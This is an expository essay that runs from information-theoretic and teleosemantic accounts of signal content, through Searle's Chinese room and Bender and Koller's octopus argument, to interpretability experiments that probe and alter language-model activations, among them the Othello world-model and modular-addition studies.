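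log₂ [ P(w | s) / P(w) ]

Suppose the probability of a fire is 0.1 in general and 0.8 when there is smoke. The entry for fire is log₂ (0.8 / 0.1), or +3 bits. The probability of no fire falls from 0.9 to 0.2, so its entry is log₂ (0.2 / 0.9), or about −2.2 bits. The content of the smoke is the pair (+3, −2.2). Weighting each entry by its new probability gives 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2.2, or just under 2 bits, which is the amount of information in the smoke. Averaging these amounts over all possible signals, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the mutual information between signals and states.

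Dretske's kind of content is then a special case. The weather station's flag flies on every day that is not calm. When it flies, the probability of calm drops from ½ to 0, and the probabilities of rain, fog and storm all double. The list is (−∞, +1, +1, +1), where −∞ marks a state that the flag rules out. In words, the flag's content is "rain, fog or storm". Smoke rules nothing out, so no such sentence captures its content.

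The list also distinguishes signals that the measures treat alike. Suppose a second station flies its flag only on calm days. Its flag shares one bit with the weather, as the first station's flag does, but its list when flying is (+1, −∞, −∞, −∞). The two flying flags carry the same amount of information but have opposite contents.

On Isaac's account, any event that changes the probability of another has content, so content is extremely common. The changes run in both directions, because fire raises the probability of smoke by the same factor as smoke raises the probability of fire. Isaac regards this as a strength. The correlation exists whether or not anyone uses it, and the user decides which event to treat as the sign. People usually treat smoke as the sign because they can see it from far away and because fire matters to them. But someone who sees flames through the window of a fire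 door can take them as a sign of smoke and cover their face before opening the door.

Godfrey-Smith objects that a receiver needs to know how probable things are now, not how much the probabilities have changed. An entry of +3 bits for fire fits both a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 and a rise from 0.01 to 0.08, but only the first is a good reason to leave the building. He suggests listing the new probabilities instead, which for the smoke gives (0.8, 0.2). He doubts that anyone has to choose between the lists, and anyone who knows the original probabilities can convert one into the other. Still, the objection shows that the list of changes is not enough to guide action by itself.

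### Smoke from a stage machine

Suppose a machine fills a theatre stage with smoke when nothing is burning, and a man in the audience runs for the exit. He has made a mistake, but did the smoke misrepresent anything?

When smoke comes from a machine and there is no fire, it signals nothing false on either Dretske's or Isaac's account. For Dretske, smoke never carried the information that there was a fire, because machines can also produce it. For Isaac, the content of smoke is that fire has become more probable, which is true over the whole range of occasions on which there is smoke. One occasion without fire does not refute this, just as one dry day does not refute a forecast of an 80% chance of rain.

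For Skyrms, a signal contains misinformation if it raises the probability of a state that is not the actual one, or lowers the probability of the actual one. The stage smoke meets this definition, but so do many honest signals. On a foggy day, the station's flag raises the probability of a storm from ⅛ to ¼, although there is no storm. Yet the flag indicates only that the day is not calm, which is true. Godfrey-Smith makes the same complaint about one of Skyrms's own examples, in which Skyrms counts it as deception when a sender withholds part of what it knows.

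Godfrey-Smith also suggests a graded measure, the distance between the new probabilities and the truth. This distance is the surprisal, −log₂ of the probability that the signal gives to the actual state. For the smoke, it is 0.3 bits when there is a fire and 2.3 bits when there is only a machine. It measures how badly a signal can mislead, but it does not divide signals into true and false.

Isaac suggests that error may arise when probabilities change over time. Suppose so many theatres open in a town that only one puff of smoke in five now comes with a fire, while the overall probability of fire stays at 0.1. If the old statistics still fix the content of smoke, that content is +3 bits for fire, while the true change is now +1 bit. Isaac leaves the details to future work. As it stands, the suggestion does not single out the stage machine's smoke as an error, because the mismatch affects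 all smoke in town, including smoke from real fires.

The probability of fire given smoke also depends on which occasions we count. Fire may be likely across all the smoke in a town, but it is very unlikely when the smoke is on a theatre stage. The formula can be applied to each set of occasions, but it does not determine which set fixes what the smoke means.

### What a signal is for

Skyrms's work on how signals arise suggests that probabilities leave something out. In his simplest model, taken from the philosopher David Lewis, a sender sees which of two states the world is in and gives one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses one of two acts. Both are rewarded if the act suits the state. At first the signals mean nothing. The sender has an urn of coloured balls for each state and chooses a signal by drawing a ball from the urn for the current state. The receiver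 has an urn for each signal and chooses an act in the same way. After each success, both add another ball of the colour they drew to the urn they drew it from. Skyrms reports a proof that, if the states are equally likely, the pair almost certainly ends up communicating perfectly. Swapping the two signals throughout would not change the rewards, so chance decides which signal ends up paired with which state.

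A sender and a receiver could be perfectly consistent even if the receiver chose the wrong act every time. The signals would carry as much information as they would if the receiver always chose the right act, so the probabilities of the states don't show the error.

Teleosemantics, a family of theories that Millikan helped to found in the 1980s, holds that what a signal is for determines its content. Mann (2023), in *The relevance of communication theory for theories of representation*, explains Millikan's version, in which natural selection or a designer has fitted a sender and a receiver to each other so that the receiver does better by acting on the signal. The signal's content is the state of the world that must hold for that act to succeed.

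The usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. Certain cells in its visual system respond to small, dark, moving things and trigger the tongue. They also respond to a pellet that an experimenter flicks past. On this theory the cells' response means "fly", or something close to it, because catching flies kept frogs with such cells alive, so the response to the pellet is false. A signal's meaning doesn't depend much on its reliability. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) mentions the call that sends vervet monkeys running for the trees. It means "snake" even if most calls are false alarms, because the calls useful enough to keep the practice going were those made when there were snakes.

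The theory treats the theatre example differently. Smoke has no function, so the smoke from the machine is not false. Biologists call such a thing a cue rather than a signal, and Mann gives another example, the sun's position, which bees use to navigate. But if the smoke sets off the fire alarm, the alarm is false, because a designer made it to go off when there is a fire. The theory seems right to place the error in the alarm rather than in the smoke.

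Shea and colleagues propose keeping both notions of content, and they give a case where the two differ. Males of some species are of high or low quality, and they attract females with a display. A female gains from mating with a high-quality male and loses from mating with a low-quality one. Displaying reduces a high-quality male's payoff by ¼ and a low-quality male's by ½. With suitable payoffs, there is a stable pattern in which all high-quality males and some low-quality males display, and females accept half of those that do. A displaying male is then as likely to be of low quality as of high quality, so the display's informational content rules out neither. Its functional content, as Shea and colleagues call it, is "high quality", because only matings with high-quality males leave both sides better off than they would be without signals. When a low-quality male displays, the functional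 content is false, and if the female accepts him, he has deceived her.

Teleosemantics has difficulties of its own:

- In the ponds where frogs evolved, flies, food and small dark moving things nearly always came together, so selection for catching one was selection for catching the others. If the response means "small dark moving thing", the frog is right about the pellet.
- Content depends on history. An exact copy of a frog that came together by chance would snap at flies just as well, but its brain states would mean nothing because no selection had shaped them. The definition that Shea and colleagues use also gives no functional content to a signal until some selection process has stabilised its use.
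- Content can depend on small differences in reward. In one of their cases, a sender gives the same signal in two equally likely states. The receiver's response earns 7 in one state and 4 in the other, and 4 is also the average it could earn without signals. The signal then means only the first state. If the 4 were a 5, it would mean "the first or the second".

These problems don't refute teleosemantics, but philosophers have not agreed on a version that settles what the frog's brain represents. Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert leave out the history of selection and tie meaning to the information that currently helps a system stay in existence. Others extend teleosemantics to language models, with training in place of natural selection.

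### Specifying the states of the world

Mann argues that Shannon's remark about meaning concerned the messages people choose to send, not the signals that encode them, and that philosophers have misread it. The digits 110 stand for the word "fog", whatever that word means to the islanders, and the receiver could not recover the message otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had compared Shannon's measure to a volume in quarts, which doesn't specify whether the liquid is paint, wine or milk. Mann replies that once someone has specified a source and a code, the theory also identifies the liquid.

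Mann accepts that turning one set of symbols into another does not by itself give the symbols content. In his view, the digits have content because someone designed the sender and the receiver to work together. He also accepts that mutual information cannot distinguish a signal from a cue.

Premise 1 therefore holds for entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information, which are single numbers, but not for everything one can do with the theory's probabilities. Given a list of the possible states of the world and the probability of each with and without a signal, the same logarithms describe what the signal indicates, but the list has to come from outside the theory. Accounts that don't use probability also need outside input. Miłkowski's *Correspondence Is Information* bases content on similarity of structure, as when people used Canaletto's detailed painting of a Warsaw square to rebuild the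 square after it was destroyed. But a picture resembles many things in many ways, so someone has to decide which features count before the picture has a definite content.

For a collection of text, it is easiest to build Skyrms's list with other words in place of states of the world. Isaac draws on 2007 work by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who represented each word by how much its presence changes the probability of every other word nearby. They compared many ways of representing words on tests that included synonym questions from an English exam for foreign learners. This list did best of all when they replaced its negative entries with zeros, but worst when they kept them. Isaac attributes the poor result to too little data. He stresses that the words in such a list carry information about each other and not about the world. For example, the list can place "fog" close to "mist", but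 it has no entry for fog itself.

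## Whether symbol processing can yield meaning

Long before large language models existed, philosophers asked whether relations among symbols could amount to meaning. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that they could not. His argument improves on the one from information theory because it concerns the program a machine runs, which determines what the machine does, rather than the measure engineers used to train it.

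### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to enthusiasts' claims that a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale literally understood the short stories it answered questions about. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Most people will say that he didn't eat it, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view behind the enthusiasts' claims, that running the right program is enough for having a mind.

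To test the view, he imagined running such a program himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside hand in Chinese writing, along with rules in English that tell him which symbols to hand back, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the writing consists of a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and to people outside, those answers look just as good. But he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the program does nothing that he isn't doing, so he concluded that the computer doesn't understand Chinese either.

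Searle later reduced the argument to three axioms in a magazine article from 1990, which MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015) excerpts for students:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic. They handle symbols without reference to any meaning.
2. Minds have contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.

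It follows that no program is enough, by itself, for having a mind. Searle said both that the room demonstrates the third axiom and that the axiom is, at one level, true by definition, but these are different claims. If "syntax" means symbols considered apart from their meaning, then syntax is not meaning. That definition doesn't settle whether a system that handles symbols in a complicated enough way would also have meaning, and only the room bears on that question.

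Searle held that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines that do. He thought brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical properties, much as plants produce sugar, and that whether another material could do the same is a question for science.

Searle also argued against the idea that brains and computers are alike because both process information. If "information" means what people take in when they read a story, he said, computers don't process any. If it means only that something goes in, changes and comes out, then stomachs and rainstorms process information too, and the likeness is trivial. This leaves out a third possibility, the informational content that smoke carries about fire, which Dretske and others think exists whether or not anyone interprets it. Searle's argument works against careless uses of the word, but it does not refute their theories.

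### Replies to the room

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and the paper he works on, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. If this "systems reply" is right, the man's ignorance doesn't show that understanding is absent, so it doesn't support the third axiom. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

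A process can go on inside a person without that person understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* cites an example from the philosopher Jack Copeland: parts of the brain solve difficult equations when someone catches a cricket ball, though the player may know no mathematics. David Cole, another critic, imagines people outside the room asking in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give Searle's height or Searle's breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is somebody other than Searle, so little follows from his own ignorance of Chinese. Searle could fairly object that none of this shows that anybody else is there, but it does show that he needs an argument to get from "I don't understand" to "nothing here understands."

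Supporters of the robot reply accept all three axioms. They agree that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it cameras, arms and legs. But they don't extend this conclusion to a machine that has connections with the world as well as a program. Searle noted that this concedes his main point, that symbol handling alone is insufficient. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still doesn't understand the symbols. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a robot and its surroundings, so his failure to understand doesn't show that every link would fail.

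Supporters of the brain-simulator reply challenge the third axiom. Suppose a program reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. They argue that if the speaker understands the story, the program should too. Searle responded by imagining a man who runs the simulation with water pipes, opening and closing valves. Each pipe connection corresponds to a synapse, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle found it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand anything. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause understanding.

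In the original Chinese room, Searle could report from the inside that he didn't understand, but with the pipes he has only the feeling that plumbing can't. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, showed what this commits Searle to by imagining surgeons who replace someone's brain cells, one by one, with chips that do the same job. On Searle's view, the patient would probably keep talking exactly as before but at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say when that would happen, or whether the patient would notice.

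David Chalmers accepts Searle's axioms for the sake of argument and attacks the step to the conclusion. In his parody, recipes are syntactic and syntax is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not enough to make a crumbly cake. A program does nothing until a machine runs it, and the running machine is a physical thing with causes and effects. Searle answered that supporters of strong AI can't appeal to the physics, since they hold that the same program makes a mind whether it runs on silicon or on water pipes. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks only the program matters, but it has much less force against someone who thinks what matters is how the parts of a running machine affect one another.

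### Networks without a rulebook

People wrote the rules and symbols in Schank's program by hand, but nobody writes a rule about restaurants for a language model. Schüle (2024) explains in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that such a model's vectors for words also depend on context, so "play" gets different numbers in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

Searle thought that neural networks made no difference to his argument. In the article that MIT excerpts, he replaces the room with a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak only English. Each does the work of one node in a network, passing results to others, and together they produce correct answers in Chinese that none of them understands. One person could also do step by step anything that a network does in parallel. This is true of language models, which run on ordinary digital hardware, so someone with a pencil could in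 principle work out every token.

A language model with seven billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. A person in the Chinese room who did one operation a second without stopping would take about 440 years to produce the first token. Daniel Dennett thought that such slowness mattered, because a system that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent. Tim Maudlin disagreed, and his argument seems stronger. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, that wouldn't show that we fail to understand our own languages. Still, nobody can picture doing calculations by hand for 440 years, which is a reason to be wary of anyone's sense of what it would be like to be in the room.

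In the original room, the man handles the very symbol that is supposed to mean "hamburger". If he is working through a network, he handles single numbers, and hamburgers are more likely to be represented by a pattern across thousands of them, most of which are also involved in much else. It is no more surprising that he finds no meaning in one number than that a single brain cell doesn't understand English. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this comparison with brain cells. They and Andy Clark accepted Searle's verdict on programs like Schank's but rejected it for networks. Searle allowed that a large enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, but denied that computation would be the reason.

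The axioms therefore apply to language models as much as to Schank's program, but the thought experiment supports the third axiom less well in their case. Searle also held that any meaning a computer seems to have is in the minds of its programmers and users, which fits language models poorly. Schank's group decided what each symbol in its program stood for, but nobody did this for the numbers inside a language model, and researchers have to run experiments to find out whether those numbers stand for anything.

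### An octopus on the line

The linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller shifted the question from running a program to learning a language. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, *M*, that pairs expressions (*E*) with the communicative intentions (*I*) they can convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intention behind it. Someone who hears "Open the window!" has to work out what the speaker wants done in the room they share. A language model's training text contains only expressions, and Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on such text has no way to learn *M*.

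They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how the second islander will reply to the first. One day it cuts the cable and takes over the second islander's side of the conversation.

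The octopus manages small talk well. Then the first islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but the second islander used to say "Cool idea, great job!" in similar-looking exchanges, so it sends that, and the first islander may well be satisfied. Later, a bear attacks her, and she begs for advice on making a weapon from a few sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would be found out at this point if she survived. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the same plea.

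Searle grants that the machine could perform perfectly, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough test. Their claim is more useful because it can be tested, and riskier because a test could prove it wrong. Current chatbots give sensible answers about bears, sticks and catapults, so the prediction can hold only if those chatbots learned from more than form.

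Symbol processing can yield meaning to a large extent. Bender and Koller argue that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, but they allow that other data could teach some meaning. Their examples include text paired with photographs, and sentence pairs that people have labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other. Developers now train many models on images and human judgments as well as text, so the claim doesn't cover those models.

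A weak point in Bender and Koller's argument is the claim that more text wouldn't help. They reason that people keep having new things to say, so the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a model can also predict from regularities that carry over to new passages, and the regularities in what people write about bears and sticks depend partly on what bears and sticks are like.

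They also consider programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, with no translated examples. They write that if these programs became as good as ones trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their view. But they suggest that one could instead conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. One could say the same about giving advice on bears, or about any other task a model does well. Someone who always said this would, like Searle, hold a view that no model's performance could count against, and would no longer be predicting anything.

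### Meaning from relations among words

According to conceptual-role semantics, the octopus may have learned part of what words mean. This family of theories holds that a symbol or mental state gets its meaning at least partly from its connections with others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state might represent kiwis because it is linked to "bird" and "flightless", while "flightless" gets its content from links to "not" and "able to fly".

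The idea works best for words like "and". Anyone who infers "it is raining" from "it is raining and the ferry is running", and who uses "and" to join sentences they already accept, has arguably grasped everything the word means. Much of mathematics may be similar. The idea works less well for most words. Suppose someone learned English from text alone. Everything they had read about left and right would be equally true of a mirror-image world with the two words swapped, so they couldn't tell from the text which world it described. Someone reading a dictionary in an unknown language is in a similar position. Many philosophers therefore combine the two ideas, holding that meaning depends partly on relations among words and partly on connections with the world.

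Searle thought that relations among symbols do not settle what the symbols mean. If he got bored in the Chinese room, he could decide that the symbols stood for chess moves, and somebody watching through the window could read them as predictions about the stock market. But it is easy to find an interpretation that fits one afternoon's slips of paper. When Searle later claimed that even a wall could count as running a word processor, Chalmers and Ned Block replied that a real computer must also be set up to respond correctly to inputs it never receives. Likewise, the chess interpretation would have to turn every question anyone might ask into a position and every answer into a sensible move. The relations among the symbols allow more than one interpretation, as with left and right, but they do not allow every interpretation.

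How much meaning can be learned from text is partly a mathematical question. In 2021 the computer scientist William Merrill and three colleagues studied a learner that can find out from text whether two expressions are equal, which programmers' code often states. The learner has to give two expressions the same representation if and only if they have the same meaning, but it doesn't have to discover what they stand for. This is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. The learner could represent each expression by the first one on a fixed list that the text equates with it, so "2 + 2" and "1 + 3" would get the same representation. But Merrill and colleagues proved that if values can depend on context, as the value of *x* does in a program, there are classes of languages for which no algorithm can do this. Natural languages are full of context-dependent words, such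 as "she" and "here".

A second proof, from 2022 by Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen, is more encouraging. It concerns entailment, where one sentence cannot be true unless another is. After "there is a dog in the kitchen", speakers rarely add "there is an animal in the kitchen", because it would be as redundant as saying the second sentence twice. If speakers followed principles like this exactly, and a model learned their habits perfectly, we could work out from the model's probabilities which sentences entail which. But real people repeat and explain themselves more than the theory allows. When Merrill and other colleagues tried a similar test on actual models in 2024, it detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted.

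These results count against the claim that nothing about meaning can be learned from form, because entailment is part of semantics on any definition and can be recovered from text under stated assumptions. But both proofs concern relations between expressions. A learner that knows "dog" entails "animal" may still be unable to pick out a dog, which is the part of meaning Bender and Koller cared about most.

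### What ability shows

The pen-pal argument also counts against Searle, since people judge one another's understanding by behaviour too. Searle replied to such objections that he was asking what understanding is, not how people detect it. He argued that the room contains perfect performance without understanding, so understanding must be more than performance.

Searle gave behaviour some weight as evidence. If a robot behaved just like a person, he wrote, it would be rational and even irresistible to credit it with thoughts, as long as we knew nothing else about it. He thought we would withdraw that credit on learning that a formal program produced the behaviour. But this follows only if we already accept that a formal program can't produce understanding, so someone who doubts Searle's third axiom has no reason to withdraw the credit.

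Critics add that if understanding makes no difference to behaviour, natural selection could never have favoured it, because it would not have affected survival or reproduction. Searle could reasonably reply that understanding may be how brains produce intelligent behaviour, even if another mechanism can produce the same behaviour without it, just as birds need feathers to fly and aeroplanes do not.

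In 2026 AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures, and computers checked the proofs step by step. These results do not refute Searle, who wrote that his adding machine could calculate but had no thoughts about numbers. He could say the same of a machine that finds proofs. Formal proof even fits his view, because a checker verifies each step by its form alone. The Churchlands, his opponents in Scientific American (1990), also held that a standard computer with the right program and enough memory and time could display any systematic pattern of responses, so the two sides were not arguing about what computers could do.

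For the same reason, we can't use the Chinese room to predict what machines will do. If a machine proves a theorem, the theorem is proved whether or not the machine understands anything. In this respect a proof differs from Searle's example of a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Andy Masley (2026), a writer on AI, complains that people who deny that AI can think often infer that it will never discover anything new, or that it can't plan and so can't be very dangerous. As he describes them, these are claims about ability, and Searle's argument doesn't support them. A machine that understood nothing, in Searle's sense, could still calculate a lethal dose or carry out a long plan to administer it.

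For anyone who rejects the third axiom, performance can be evidence of understanding, but the strength of that evidence depends on what else could explain the performance. BERT, a language model from 2018, did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao then added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that particular words no longer hinted at the right answer. BERT's score fell to chance, which showed that it had been relying on those hints. Such shortcuts are a poor explanation for a proof of an open conjecture, because no one knew the answer beforehand and the wording could not hint at it. Such a proof is good evidence that the system can reason about mathematics, where relations among symbols may be most of what there is to grasp, but weaker evidence that it understands a word like "hamburger".

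## What language models represent internally

Even if a model answers every question about hamburgers correctly, people can still disagree about whether it understands the word. Researchers can also look inside the model at its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces for every token as it processes a text. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the activations, change some of them and let the rest of the network run, which is far more access than neuroscientists have to a living brain.

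The numbers inside a language model contain many patterns, so it helps to define in advance what makes a pattern a representation of something, such as the weather. First, information about the weather has to be readable from the pattern. Second, changing the pattern has to change the output in the way different weather would. Third, the model has to use the pattern in tasks that involve the weather, so that the pattern helps explain why the model succeeds. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take the second and third conditions from recent philosophical work and use them to judge experiments on language models.

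### Reading a model's activations

A probe is a small separate program that predicts some fact from a model's activations, such as whether a text mentions a politician. To build this probe, a researcher collects texts that mention politicians and texts that don't, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. A training program then adjusts the probe until it sorts these labelled examples correctly, and the researcher tests it on new texts. The researcher has to choose the examples carefully, because if the texts without politicians mention no people at all, the probe may learn to detect people in general.

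The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · x + b

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, and a positive score means "present". Suppose there are only three activations, the weights are (2, −1, 0) and *b* is −1. Activations of (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) score 1.6 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe detects a politician. Activations of (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) score −0.9, so it doesn't. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie. Many researchers think that models store most of their concepts as such directions.

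A successful probe proves little about what a network represents, because the probe may do the computation itself. If a network merely copied a list of moves in a board game into its activations, the mutual information between the activations and the board position would be as high as possible, since the moves determine the position. A powerful enough probe could then work out the position, although the network had done nothing towards it. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar case, a climate model with no variable for jet streams. A program with the right background knowledge could still find jet streams in the model's activity, but nobody would say that the model understands them.

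Probes can also succeed by chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, so some seemed, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues report that probes, and even some methods that test causes, can also produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. One precaution is to run the same probe on an untrained network and check whether it does worse.

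### Changing the activations

An intervention tests the second condition. The researcher runs the model on a text, pauses at one layer, adds or removes some amount of a chosen direction, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the direction represents what the researcher thinks it does, the output should change accordingly.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. Researchers call these items features, and work out what each one stands for by checking which inputs activate it. The bridge feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it, and reached its highest values only when the bridge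 was present. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The result shows that the feature affects what the model writes about the bridge, but it shows less about what the feature does at ordinary strength, because no ordinary text pushes it that high. In a stricter test, researchers set the activations to the values they would have if the facts were different, then check whether the output fits the altered facts. Researchers can also delete a direction (ablation) to see whether the model gets worse at a task. If it doesn't, the model either wasn't relying on that direction or had another way to do the task.

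### A network that kept track of a board

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each disc placed must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the record of moves doesn't directly show who owns a square now.

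In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. The network never received the rules or a picture of the board, only sequences of moves, each written as the name of one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. After training on the largest dataset, about 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, its top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times. It did almost as well when the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data and tested it on those games, so it can't simply have memorized games.

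Li and colleagues then built probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. On an untrained network, the second kind of probe got about a quarter wrong. Training had therefore made the position much easier to read, which rules out the dead-salmon explanation.

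The researchers changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, let the network finish, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves omitted) without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network could not have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games, so it must have been using something like the rules together with the position. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also treats these interventions as confirming that the internal board has a causal role.

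The linear probes had failed because the researchers chose the wrong labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", according to whether each disc belonged to the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes read the whole board almost perfectly, and adding a direction to the activations was enough to change the network's moves. The new labels suit the task better because the rules are the same for both players. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction could represent "black" throughout a game. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove much either, since the model may use different categories from the ones researchers test for.

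Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

Other findings complicate the account of the internal board. Nanda and colleagues found signs that the network relied on it less towards the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. A later analysis found that the network used many narrow rules, including one that updated certain squares only when someone played A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Beckmann and Queloz found that the directions for the squares form a rough grid like the board itself. But Li and colleagues had found a fainter grid when they applied the same analysis to random transformations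 of the moves, so the method may produce some of the pattern.

### Maps, dates and programs

Othello is a small closed world in which the game record contains every fact. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for similar internal representations in ordinary language models. They gave Llama 2 the names of roughly 40,000 places around the world, recorded the model's activations at the end of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. With the largest model, the probes accounted for about 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places not used to train them. For places within New York City, the figure was under half. Probes for the year in which a historical figure died accounted for about 84% of the variation.

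Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe to read the coordinates of places from a language model's activations. When they left whole countries out of the training data, the probe did worse on places in those countries, though still much better than chance. Some of the model's apparent map may therefore come from the probe, which can learn where France is and put every French town there. Most of their evidence concerned whether the coordinates could be read, rather than how the model uses them.

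Charles Jin and Martin Rinard at MIT designed a control for how much of a probe's result comes from the probe itself. They trained a language model on about a million small programs that guided a robot around a grid. The training text showed the grid before and after each program ran, but not the steps in between. By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks, and probes could read the robot's position and direction after each instruction from the model's activations.

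Jin and Rinard tested whether the probes themselves were computing the robot's positions. They gave the instructions new meanings, so that the same program sent the robot somewhere else, then recalculated the positions and trained new probes on the old activations. If the probes had done all the computation, either set of meanings would have been equally easy to learn. The new probes did worse, so the activations already reflected the original meanings.

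An internal map can also be badly wrong without much effect on performance. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always gave possible turns, but the street map implied by their directions contained streets that don't exist, some of them crossing over others at impossible angles. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, one network's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. They also found that an Othello network trained on random games formed a largely coherent representation of the game, while one trained on championship games did not. Expert players avoid most of the legal moves, so records of their games contain less information about the rules.

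### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from an idea common among philosophers who study knowledge, that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three kinds of understanding according to what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this by responding to the bridge's name, to "the colored bridge in SF" and to a photograph of it.

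A model has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects concepts in the way the facts connect them. When a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, certain parameters add the feature for San Francisco, and the model can then use the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco later in the text. The facts can also change as the model reads, as the positions on the board do in a game of Othello.

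Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a very small network on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which wraps round to 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon memorized its training examples but failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

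From its parameters, the researchers worked out the method the network had found. It treats each number as a turn around a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn, so that adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. The wrapping then takes care of itself. To choose an answer to *a* + *b*, the network in effect gives every candidate *c* a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

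Each *k* stands for a circle that turns *k* times as fast as the basic one. On the basic circle, 13, the right answer to 55 + 71, scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. On a circle that turns 41 times as fast, 14 scores −0.65. Fast circles also have near-ties, but with different wrong answers, so with five well-chosen speeds only 13 scores highly on every circle.

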